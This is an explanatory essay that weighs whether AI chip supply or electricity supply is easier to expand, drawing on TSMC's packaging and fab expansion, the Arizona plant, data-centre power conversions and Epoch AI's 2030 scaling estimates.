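# Can money and time expand the supply of AI chips more easily than the supply of electricity?

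## The claim, and what turns chips into working data centres

AI systems run on specialised processors, usually called AI chips or GPUs (graphics processing units). Companies install them by the hundred thousand in buildings called data centres. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site also needs power for cooling. The largest sites now need around a gigawatt (GW) in total, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Computing power for AI therefore depends on both semiconductor manufacturing and electricity supply, and anyone who forecasts AI progress has to judge which will run short first.

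A common argument in AI forecasting is that electricity supply will be harder to expand than chip supply. On this view, a chip shortage would raise prices and profits, the profits would pay for new factories, and the factories would end the shortage within a few years. Electricity depends on grids, permits and the consent of people who live near the lines and plants, and money can't speed up any of these by much. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that quite soon "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on" (Fortune, 2026). His companies buy AI chips and sell solar equipment, and he also argued for solar power there. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, takes the same position. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expected power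 to run short first and chip manufacturing next.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made the fullest case for the claim in June 2024, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He called power probably the single biggest constraint on supply and chips a smaller one. AI chips took up less than a tenth of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, so AI could grow for some time by taking a larger share. Memory and packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory) were in short supply, but TSMC was already building new packaging plants. Growth beyond that would take dozens of new factories at around $20 billion each, which he still judged doable. He thought electricity would be harder to expand. The US had little spare capacity, long contracts tied up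 most of it, a large nuclear plant took a decade to build, and total generation had risen barely 5% in ten years.

Aschenbrenner did not think the country lacked energy, though. He estimated that 100 GW of gas-fired plants would cost about $100 billion and that builders could finish an efficient gas plant in about two years. He argued that permits, utility regulation, environmental review and corporate climate pledges could together stretch a project of a few years to a decade or more. So the strongest form of the claim is fairly narrow, that money is enough to build the plants but not to get permission to build them quickly.

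Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said much the same on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024. He said the GPU shortage was easing, while new power plants, and transmission lines that cross other people's land, required "many years of lead time". When the interviewer asked whether energy was ultimately a money problem for a company with a trillion dollars to spend, Zuckerberg answered, "I think it's time."

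Aschenbrenner himself saw a weak point on the chip side. He worried that TSMC would not try to expand fast enough, because its managers expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year. Money can end a chip shortage only if the company that owns the factories decides to spend it, and that company may expect less demand than its customers do.

### From design to a powered building

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and pay a foundry, a company that makes other firms' chips, to manufacture them. Google and Amazon design AI chips too. TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips. Intel designs processors and also runs its own fabs (the factories that make chips on silicon wafers), though it sells few AI chips. People who make the claim often list TSMC, Nvidia, Intel and AMD together as the firms whose investment will expand supply, but spending on design does not increase manufacturing capacity.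 A billion dollars that AMD spends on design gives buyers a better chip or a second supplier, but adds no fab capacity unless AMD uses its money to book or finance some.

TSMC prints the processor dies on wafers. For the finest patterns it uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC then joins dies and memory into one part using a method called CoWoS, the main form of advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies wafers, memory and packaging as the three principal bottlenecks and judges that all three have been tight since 2023. They are also needed in order, starting with wafers. In Epoch's accounts for the end of September 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips,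 the generation it was then selling, had already used their wafers but were still waiting for packaging and memory.

Most of what a cloud company pays for chips stays with the designer. Epoch estimates that the components used by the four largest designers in 2025 cost roughly $53 billion. Nvidia alone sold $194 billion of data-centre products in its financial year to January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026). The figures are not exactly comparable, because Nvidia's sales include networking gear and whole systems, but the gap is large. The money that stays with the designer helps to build a fab only if the designer passes it on in orders or prepayments.

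Finished chips go into servers. Nvidia's standard unit for large customers, the GB200 NVL72, is a cabinet that Nvidia lists as holding 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. For its American production, Nvidia relies on TSMC in Arizona for the chips, Amkor and SPIL for packaging, and Foxconn and Wistron in Texas for assembly.

The cabinets then need a building with cooling and a power supply. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, known as the hyperscalers, are the largest data centre owners. Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Eaton supply electrical and cooling equipment, and GE Vernova builds gas turbines. The electricity comes from a utility over a grid connection, which a developer may have to queue for, or from an on-site power plant. "Land, power, cooling, networking, and systems must scale in parallel," Nvidia told its shareholders.

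### The binding constraint

Nvidia's shareholders heard "in parallel" because chips, buildings and power are complements, meaning each is useless without the others. Usable computing capacity is limited by whichever is smallest of the chips delivered, the buildings finished and the power connected. Suppose a company has chips that need 3 GW, finished halls for 2.5 GW and a grid connection for 2 GW. It can run only 2 GW of chips, and adding more chips or halls wouldn't change that. Power is its binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output.

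Whether chips or electricity limits AI computing depends on the place and time. Fortune reported in January 2026 that two large data centres in Santa Clara, Nvidia's home town, might stand empty for years while they waited for electricity. At the same time, a company elsewhere with a connected hall and a late chip order would be short of chips. Any statement about "the" constraint on AI computing therefore summarises thousands of such cases. Musk himself exempted China, where he called the growth in electricity "tremendous".

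Which input is the bottleneck also depends on the amounts available, but arguments about power often rest on growth rates instead. For example, a teaching calculator from a Stanford course has chips growing 45% a year by default, memory bandwidth 28%, network links 35% and energy 15%, and it labels the slowest-growing input, energy, as the bottleneck. Its makers call it a toy and warn that it leaves out regional differences and the links between inputs. A more serious problem is that the slowest-growing input need not be the scarcest. If a region has 10 GW of power but only enough chips to use 5 GW, and both grow at the calculator's default rates, chips remain the shortage for three years.

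A version of the claim from late 2026 contains the same mistake. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* gets its ten by dividing two growth rates compiled by the insurance broker Howden: 19% a year for data centres' power demand and 2% for the grid. It does not mean that data centres need ten times the electricity that exists. The article puts them at 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds about 1% of the total each year, half of what the grid gains. If both rates held, data centres would absorb all of the grid's growth only when their share passed about 10.5%, in roughly five years. That is close to 2030, the year by which the article expects a lack of power to halt new construction, with hardware shortages easing by early 2028. The forecast may well be right, and growth in other customers' demand would bring the date forward, but the tenfold figure is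 not evidence for it.

The rule that the smallest input sets the limit has one exception. A site that is short of power gains nothing from more chips of the same kind, but it does gain from better chips, because they do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at about 40% a year. A company with a fixed grid connection therefore still has reason to replace old chips with new ones, and its computing can grow even if its power supply can't.

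### How many chips a gigawatt runs

Chips and electricity can be compared by working out how many chips a given amount of power can run. Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power. A 1 GW site would therefore have about 400 MW for GPUs, enough to run about 400,000 of them if each draws about 1 kW.

The 40% comes from multiplying three factors. For every watt the GPUs draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, including its other processors and internal links. Switches and management machines outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. The total is 2.44 watts, so the GPUs draw 41% of the data centre's power.

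Others put it higher. Hannah Ritchie, who writes on energy data, gives 50% to 60% for hyperscale sites in Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*|

Ritchie's figure is a share of energy used over time, while Emberson and Cottier's is a share of power at peak demand, when cooling also works hardest. Most of the gap between them comes from power used outside the servers. Epoch's factors imply that servers take 63% of a site's power, while Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts the share at about 75% for AI-focused hyperscale sites. Using 75% raises the GPUs' share to 49%, close to the bottom of Ritchie's range. The peak figure is better for sizing a grid connection, which has to carry the site's highest load.

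The 1 kilowatt figure fits one particular chip, Nvidia's B200. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists the B200 at 1,000 watts and the earlier H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts. Epoch took its 1.53 from the GB200 cabinet, whose GPUs can run at 1,200 watts, and the GPUs in its successor, the GB300, can run at up to 1,400. Pairing the 41% with the wattage of the chips it describes gives a smaller count.

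| Processor power | Processors' share of site power | Processors in 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | 40% | 400,000 |
| 1.0 kW | 50% to 60% (Ritchie) | 500,000 to 600,000 |
| 1.2 kW (GB200) | 41% | about 340,000 |
| 1.4 kW (GB300) | 41% | about 290,000 |

So 400,000 is accurate to within about a third for recent Nvidia chips. The count is lower for newer chips, but that does not mean less computing. At 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI work, Shiller's table rates a B200 at 2.25 times an H100, so 400,000 B200s match 900,000 H100s.

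Nvidia's sales figures provide a loose outside check on the conversion. The company says customers have deployed nearly 9 GW of Blackwell capacity, which converts to 3 to 3.7 million chips, and Shiller cites an Nvidia announcement of more than 3.5 million Blackwell processors sold. The two counts cover different periods, so the agreement is only rough.

Chip sales can also be converted into gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of all AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 by 2.5 and arrived at about 30 GW. Rated power is a maximum, and actual draw varies with the work, so the chips would need that much only if all of them ran at full power at once. The estimate measures chip supply and doesn't show that 30 GW of connected data centres existed to house the chips.

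### Three meanings of "solved with money and time"

People who say that money and time will solve a shortage may mean that supply can grow at all, grow soon enough, or grow at a price buyers will pay. For the same input, some of these claims can be true and others false.

Chips and electricity hardly differ in whether their supply can grow at all. Aschenbrenner wrote that the power constraint "can, must, and will be solved", and calculated that the gas fields around Pennsylvania alone produced enough gas to generate almost 150 GW. He did not claim that chip supply can expand while power supply cannot.

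The claim is strongest on how soon supply can grow, but the usual comparison is uneven. Aschenbrenner compared a wait of about a year for GPUs with much longer waits for power, land and permits, but that year is the time to get chips from existing factories. For new factories, he noted that TSMC had taken five years to double its capacity and would have to expand at least twice as fast. The 5% rise in American electricity generation over a decade is also weak evidence that power supply is hard to expand, because utilities had expected little new demand and had little reason to build.

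Some of the delay in expanding electricity supply also comes from limited manufacturing capacity. The policy analyst Arnab Datta told Lawfare that new power faces economic, legal, political and environmental barriers, and mentioned that GE Vernova's gas turbines were sold out until 2030. Investment in factories can end a turbine shortage, just as it can end a memory chip shortage. Permit delays and local opposition can't be resolved the same way, so the claim is strongest where they cause the wait.

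Electricity looks easiest to expand when judged on price. Shiller estimates that 1% of the world's electricity would cost under $100 billion a year. Nvidia alone took in $194 billion from data-centre products in its financial year to January 2026. He expects delivering electricity to the right places to be difficult in the near term, but doubts that it will be the critical bottleneck in the long run. Aschenbrenner's estimate for 100 GW of gas plants is $100 billion, compared with more than $1 trillion for the computing cluster they would power. A company with idle chips can therefore afford to pay far above the normal rate to get power sooner.

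Higher power costs can also delay data centres, because other customers on the same grid cannot absorb them. Utilities usually recover the cost of grid expansion from all their customers, and TechRadar reported expert predictions that power costs in some states could rise by as much as 50% by 2030. Households that expect to pay for a data centre's power lines have a reason to oppose those lines. In January 2026, according to Fortune, the Trump administration and 13 governors pressed PJM, the operator of the largest American grid, to hold an auction in which technology firms would bid for 15-year contracts to build power plants, so that the cost would fall on the data centres.

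## 2020 to 2024: two chip shortages and what investment did about them

Two shortages since 2020 show how far and how quickly investment can expand chip supply. The first came during the pandemic, when buyers of many kinds of chips wanted more wafers than the world's fabs could make. The second began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TSMC could make the processor dies for AI chips but did not have enough packaging lines to join them to memory.

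### The pandemic shortage

TSMC responded to the first shortage by working to get more wafers out of its existing fabs and by raising its capital spending (what a company spends on plant, buildings and equipment) to $30 billion, according to its *2021 Business Overview*. Its 2020 budget had been $17.2 billion, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Spend $100B on Fabs and R&D Over Next Three Years*. Only the extra output from existing fabs could help quickly, because a new fab takes two to three years to build.

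| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $17.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $30 billion | up 74% |
| 2022 | about $36 billion | up about 20% |
| 2023 | about $30 billion | down about 16% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | down about 2% |

In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief gave spending totals of $167 billion for the previous five years and $101 billion for the previous three. Subtracting the years that TSMC reported separately leaves about $36 billion for 2022 and $30 billion for 2023. The 2022 figure is at least $4 billion below the $40 to $44 billion budget that Evertiq's *TSMC earmarks $40+ billion for manufacturing expansion* reported at the start of that year. In 2024 TSMC spent no more than it had in 2021.

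The general chip shortage was over by 2023, when TSMC's revenue fell 8.7% in US dollars (TSMC 2024). Many of the fabs that companies had started in response were not yet open. Semiconductor Digest, citing the trade association SEMI, lists 48 new high-volume fabs due to start operating in 2024 and 32 more in 2025. Some handle wafers as small as 50 millimetres, so not all of them could make AI chips. Investment was therefore only part of the reason the shortage ended. TSMC added capacity for about 1.2 million wafers a year in 2022, but weaker demand probably helped as much as new factories did.

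TSMC's spending then fell in both of the years after ChatGPT's release, while cloud companies were raising theirs. In *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that TSMC did not believe the forecasts for AI, and that its caution caused the shortage of AI chips a few years later. He thinks the caution was rational because nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending, so it still has to pay for a fab if the orders don't come. By building less, TSMC avoided that risk, but cloud companies lost sales because they couldn't get enough chips.

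Part of the fall has a simpler explanation. Even in 2025, AI chips brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue. In 2023 its total sales were shrinking, and because it earned most of its money from chips for phones and other products, it had little reason to build faster. Either way, for two years the high prices customers paid for AI chips did not lead TSMC to spend more. Aschenbrenner had worried about this weakness.

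### Building a leading-edge fab

A company building a fab first needs a site, which can cover hundreds of acres. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) lists the requirements. The ground must be free of vibration, which rules out earthquake zones and land near highways, railways or airports. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The power supply must also be uninterrupted. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, fabs there shut down for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million. In the United States, the company also needs environmental and other permits from federal, state and local authorities.

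Next, builders put up the shell, the building that will hold the equipment. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, told an industry symposium that a large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building. Semiconductor Digest reported his figures, which also include 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of work. Inside the shell of a fab this size, builders fit out a clean room of about 40,000 square metres, where filters keep dust off the wafers.

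Most of a fab's cost is the tools that process the wafers. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts equipment at over 80% of the total, while VerWey puts the shell at 20% to 40%, which would leave at most 80% for equipment. A large fab holds about 2,000 tools, and technicians connect each one to around 50 supplies of power, gas, water and chemicals. ASML ships a single EUV machine in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

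Once the tools are running, engineers still have to raise the yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50% to 85% for the most advanced processes. Larger dies have lower yields because a single defect spoils more silicon, and the dies in AI chips are among the largest.

VerWey studied 635 fabs that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permits and design. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when the Taiwanese average was 642. The sample leaves out extensions to existing sites, which TSMC often builds, so it may overstate how long the company needs in Taiwan.

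Blaschitz's figures, which include permits and design, show a wider gap between countries, with a very large fab taking about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and to builders who don't work around the clock. Blaschitz also attributes it to experience, because Taiwanese contractors build fabs all the time and can work from drawings with half the detail that Western ones need. Construction costs about twice as much in the West, but tools cost roughly the same everywhere, so Exyte estimates that the whole fab costs only about 20% more.

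Permits and a shortage of workers delay American fabs, just as they delay American power plants. But a chip company can avoid the delay by building elsewhere. A data centre in Virginia can use processors made in Taiwan and delivered by air, but its electricity has to come from a plant that a power line can reach.

### TSMC's Arizona plant

TSMC announced its first leading-edge fab in the United States on 15 May 2020 (TSMC, 2020). It planned to spend about $12 billion on the Arizona plant by 2029 and make 20,000 wafers a month there, with construction starting in 2021 and production in 2024.

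Construction of TSMC's Arizona plant began in April 2021. By July 2023 TSMC was starting to install the most advanced tools, but its chairman, Mark Liu, told analysts that it could not find enough skilled workers to install them (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). Fortune (2023) reported that the company had hoped to start production by late 2024 and now expected to start in 2025. TSMC planned to send technicians from Taiwan to train the American workers, according to IET, the British engineering institution.

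TSMC told shareholders that the fab had begun high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, ahead of its revised schedule, with yields comparable to those of its Taiwanese fabs. That was still within the year TSMC had named in 2020.

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 1,300 days to go from the start of construction to volume production, twice the Taiwanese average. The main tool installation began a little over two years in, and the remaining work took about another year and a half. TSMC first planned to open the second fab in 2026, later moved the date to 2028, and in January 2026 brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because customers wanted more chips. When TSMC made that last change, the building was already complete, but volume production was still at least a year and a half away, a gap similar to the first fab's.

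The American subsidy came too late to speed up the first fab. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided the money, in August 2022, 16 months after construction began. The Commerce Department agreed preliminary terms with TSMC in April 2024 and made the final award that November, for up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. According to NIST, which runs the programme, the government pays the grant in stages as TSMC meets milestones. The Arizona Technology Council reported that about $1 billion was due by the end of 2024.

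The subsidy may have had more effect on how much TSMC built in Arizona, though it didn't give the company a faster way to build. TSMC's 2020 announcement mentioned a commitment of support from the federal and state governments, so it may have expected help from the start. By the time of the award, according to NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, the plan had grown from one fab at $12 billion to three at more than $65 billion, including the company's most advanced planned processes. If Exyte is right that a Western fab costs 20% more, building the three in Arizona would add about $11 billion to their cost, and the grant would cover about 60% of that.

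The Arizona fab also left the United States dependent on Taiwan, because its wafers still had to go there for packaging, as Stratechery notes. TSMC (2025) added two American packaging plants to its plans when it raised its planned investment to $165 billion, but in January 2026 it was still applying for permits to build the first.

### The packaging shortage

Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between an AI chip's processor and its memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process connects them through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring. TSMC tests a finished processor wafer, cuts it into dies, and places the dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on interposers that are still part of a 12-inch wafer. It then cuts that wafer into separate packages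 and mounts each one on a substrate, the base that connects the chip to a circuit board.

Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. A mistake during packaging is expensive because TSMC has to throw away the processor dies and memory along with the package. Epoch AI estimates the yield of the older version of CoWoS at 95% to 99%. The version Nvidia needed for its Blackwell chips had lower yields until Nvidia changed part of the design in late 2024.

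Analysts measure packaging capacity in interposer wafers a month, and the number of wafers a chip designer needs is

wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield).

When Nvidia moved to Blackwell, which combines more than one processor die with more memory, each chip needed a larger interposer, so fewer fit on a wafer. A fivefold rise in wafers therefore does not mean a fivefold rise in chips, though each new chip does more computing.

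TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI uses estimates from TrendForce, a market research firm, and from the website SemiWiki. Nenni's SemiWiki article, *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, gives the range for each year.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast of June 2026) | 120,000 to 140,000 |

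Capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, based on the midpoint of each range. The 2026 figure comes from investor estimates reported in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The investors also expected other packaging companies to add a further 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. TSMC said in May 2026 that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year on average from 2022 to 2027.

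The expansion also went faster than planned. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, reported a target that, starting from the middle of the 2024 range, would have meant about 96,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast only 88,000 because it expected shipments of Nvidia's best chips to slow. In this part of the supply chain, demand led TSMC to build more than it had intended, and the extra capacity arrived within two years.

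### Why packaging could grow so fast

Part of the reason is that TSMC started with very little CoWoS capacity. At the end of 2023 it had less than the 20,000 wafers a month it had planned for its first Arizona fab. Adding 55,000 a month over two years meant building a few plants, while a fivefold increase in leading-edge logic from its early 2024 level would have meant adding about 620,000 a month, according to Epoch AI's figures.

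Packaging plants are also easier to build. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the transistors on a processor, so TSMC doesn't need EUV machines to make it. The company can also convert existing factories. It bought one in Tainan from the display-panel maker Innolux and expected small-scale production there by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). TSMC set aside 70% to 80% of its 2026 budget for advanced manufacturing processes and only 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined.

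Even so, the equipment took time to arrive. TechPowerUp repeated a Taiwanese report from October 2024 that toolmakers' delivery slots for 2025 were almost full and that TSMC had already placed its orders for 2026.

Wafer output also grew over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs produced about 466,000 leading-edge wafers in the first quarter of 2024 and about 1,085,000 in the last quarter of 2025, 2.3 times as many. Output of 3-nanometre wafers alone rose more than fivefold. Epoch divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer to get these numbers, so a rise in prices would look like a rise in output. However, an independent count of 3-nanometre wafers is only 4% to 12% lower than Epoch's.

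Most of this growth must have come from fabs that TSMC had paid for before it knew how large AI demand would be. TSMC had allocated 70% to 80% of its record 2022 budget to advanced processes, including 3-nanometre. A fab started in early 2023 in response to ChatGPT could hardly have produced wafers before the end of 2024, even if it had been built at the average speed for Taiwan. TSMC could therefore expand packaging during the AI boom, but its fab capacity depended on the demand it had expected two or three years earlier.

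### Why it stayed sold out

Packaging remained scarce because the chip designers used the new lines as fast as TSMC opened them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's use of CoWoS doubled from about 187,000 wafers in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025. This increase took up about two-thirds of the capacity TSMC had added. The price did little to discourage the designers, because the $8.3 billion that the four largest spent on packaging in 2025 was small next to Nvidia's revenue from the chips.

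The shortage was worst in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 98% to 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity. Their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. The remaining 14% to 17% includes other designers' chips and errors in the estimates, as well as any spare capacity. In mid-2025, lines for the older version of CoWoS had some spare capacity, while those for Blackwell remained full. By the second half of the year, high-bandwidth memory had become scarcer than packaging, so more packaging alone would not have produced many more chips.

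The gap had not closed by the middle of 2026. Investors cited by TrendForce estimated in June that CoWoS supply was about 20% below demand, and expected the shortfall to narrow to 10% by the end of the year and ease further in 2027. If they are right, TSMC will have expanded its capacity about ninefold since the end of 2023 and still have a waiting list. By the end of 2024, about a year of investment had more than doubled the number of wafers TSMC could package. That would have ended the shortage if demand had stayed at its 2023 level, but demand had grown and customers were still short.

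### How much of the supply AI had taken

Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. It therefore concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

Epoch estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes by the price of a wafer, then scaling up the result because TSMC makes only about 90% of the world's total. For memory it used the market size published by Micron, one of the three suppliers, and for packaging the monthly capacities given above. It then used sales and inventory figures to estimate how many chips each designer had produced, and worked out the wafers, packaging and memory those chips would have needed. Components go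 into a chip weeks before it ships, so Epoch compared each year's chips with supply from a slightly earlier period. It ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and reported the median.

Almost none of these inputs are public. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch infers the number of chips from assumed prices. It also guesses how much of Nvidia's and AMD's inventory is AI chips and how far along in production those chips are. It leaves out inventory held for Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimates those two companies' shares.

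Epoch later rebuilt the model and published slightly lower shares for 2025, about 87% of packaging, 90% of memory and 10% of logic. The new model assumes a larger total supply of packaging, which alone could explain why the packaging share fell from over 90%. Its figure for Nvidia's packaging share is close to other analysts' estimates. No plausible error would close the gap between 87% for packaging and 10% for logic, so the main finding holds even if the individual numbers are wrong.

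AI companies could still take a larger share of existing logic output by outbidding other customers, as Aschenbrenner had argued. Doubling their 12% share would have meant taking about one in seven of the wafers used by makers of phones, personal computers and other products. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined. But AI companies already had nearly all the packaging and memory output, so they could outbid only each other. To get more, they had to wait for suppliers to build new production lines.

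## 2024 to mid-2025: forecasts that electricity would run out first

In the spring of 2024, chip designers were still waiting for TSMC to package their chips, and the packaging shortage would get worse before it eased. But some of the largest buyers had begun to worry about electricity, because they were planning data centres several times larger than any that existed and expected to have the chips before the power.

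In an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said many data centres drew 50 to 100 megawatts (MW) and a big one might draw 150 MW. Nobody had built a 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) site, and he did not expect one within a year. Meta was due to own about 350,000 GPUs by the end of 2024, but its two largest training clusters, groups of linked chips that work on one model, held only 22,000 to 24,000 each. He said Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. A company could therefore own plenty of chips, spread over many buildings, and still lack one site with enough power to use them together.

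In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from about 100 MW in 2024 to 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States generates. Chips looked easier to obtain, since he estimated that the world's entire 2024 output of AI chips would almost fill the 2028 cluster. He added in a footnote that power would be much easier to find if developers could split the work among 100 locations.

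His rough totals for the whole AI industry point less clearly to power.

| Year | AI's power use as a share of US electricity | AI chips as a share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% to 2% | 5% to 10% |
| 2026 | 5% | about 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | about 100% |
| 2030 | 100% | about 400% |

On these numbers, AI would need all of TSMC's existing leading-edge output two years before it needed as much electricity as the United States generates. Some of the data centres would be abroad, so the electricity column overstates the burden on the American grid. Whether power is the tighter limit therefore depends on how much of the existing supply of each AI companies can take from other users. They can outbid phone makers for wafers more freely than they can outbid other electricity customers because, as Epoch AI noted, regulators scrutinise what American utilities charge.

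Using wafers for AI chips instead of phone processors also raises electricity use without any new fab. Phones accounted for almost half of the demand for leading-edge chips, but their processors are designed to save energy and sit idle for most of the day, while AI chips run close to full power around the clock. Aschenbrenner, who credited the point to the researcher Carl Shulman, used it to explain why electricity demand could soar before fabs ran short of capacity.

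### Epoch AI's four limits

Epoch AI made a much more detailed comparison in its 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* The computing used to train the largest AI models had been growing about fourfold a year. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), a 2 followed by 25 zeros. If that trend continued, the largest training runs would reach about 2e29 FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 and the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

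Epoch identified four things that might stop the trend, estimated how large a training run each would allow in 2030, and compared the results. It gave 80% ranges, so it thought there was a one-in-five chance that the true value would fall outside each range.

| Limit | Supply available in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
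| Chips | computing equal to 20 to 400 million H100s | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Data was the least certain of the four limits. Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unique text, and that images and video might triple the usable total. Latency, the time that signals and calculations take to pass through a model's layers, limits how quickly a model can be trained. Developers normally train a model on one batch of data before starting the next, so a training run can't take less time than its batches take in sequence, however many chips they buy. That limit was well above the trend.

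Epoch first estimated how much power a training run would need if the trend continued. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of mid-2024, on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW at 1,700 watts each, including servers and cooling. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW.

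It then estimated how much power one company could get. American data centres had a total capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year, in line with utilities' plans. Ordinary data centres would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times AI's capacity at the end of 2023. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for one training run, which would be about 8 GW spread over several sites.

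The method subtracts one large number from another, so a small change in growth changes the answer a great deal. Epoch thought total growth of 10% to 30% a year was achievable. With other data centres growing as before, about 12 GW would be left for AI at 10% and about 134 GW at 30%. The company's share would be 3 GW at the low end and 35 GW at the high end, which accounts for most of the width of Epoch's 2 to 45 GW range.

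Epoch assumed that production of data-centre GPUs would grow by 30% to 100% a year, the pace at which TSMC and the memory makers were then expanding packaging and HBM. It expected leading-edge wafer output to grow by only 5% to 20% a year, with about a fifth of the wafers going to these GPUs, and chips to get 44% faster each year. It added up the chips made by 2030 and assumed that the largest company would have 10% to 40% of them and use most of its share for training. Its central estimate was that one training run could use computing power equal to 100 million H100s. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million.

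Epoch's central estimates therefore put the available power at about a third more than the trend required, and the supply of chips at about five times the number required. Epoch considered power likely to be the first limit, but did not expect a shortage of power or chips to stop the trend before 2030.

The two estimates rest on different assumptions about how suppliers respond to demand. Epoch assumed that chip makers would expand quickly, as they had announced. It also assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts already forecast, and called this conservative. But utilities' forecasts can change fast. Georgia Power said in 2022 that it would need 17 times as much new electricity as it had expected 18 months earlier. A forecast that holds electricity suppliers to their current plans but lets chip makers accelerate is likely to find that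 electricity runs out first.

Epoch's study, the one most often cited for a power limit, also argued that power "may be more malleable" than chip manufacturing. It noted that the energy industry is less concentrated and that suppliers had expanded American capacity by 100 GW before. The country added a net 250 GW of gas-fired plants between 2000 and 2010. Epoch judged that suppliers could add another 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead, whereas new fabs needed large investments and highly specialised workers.

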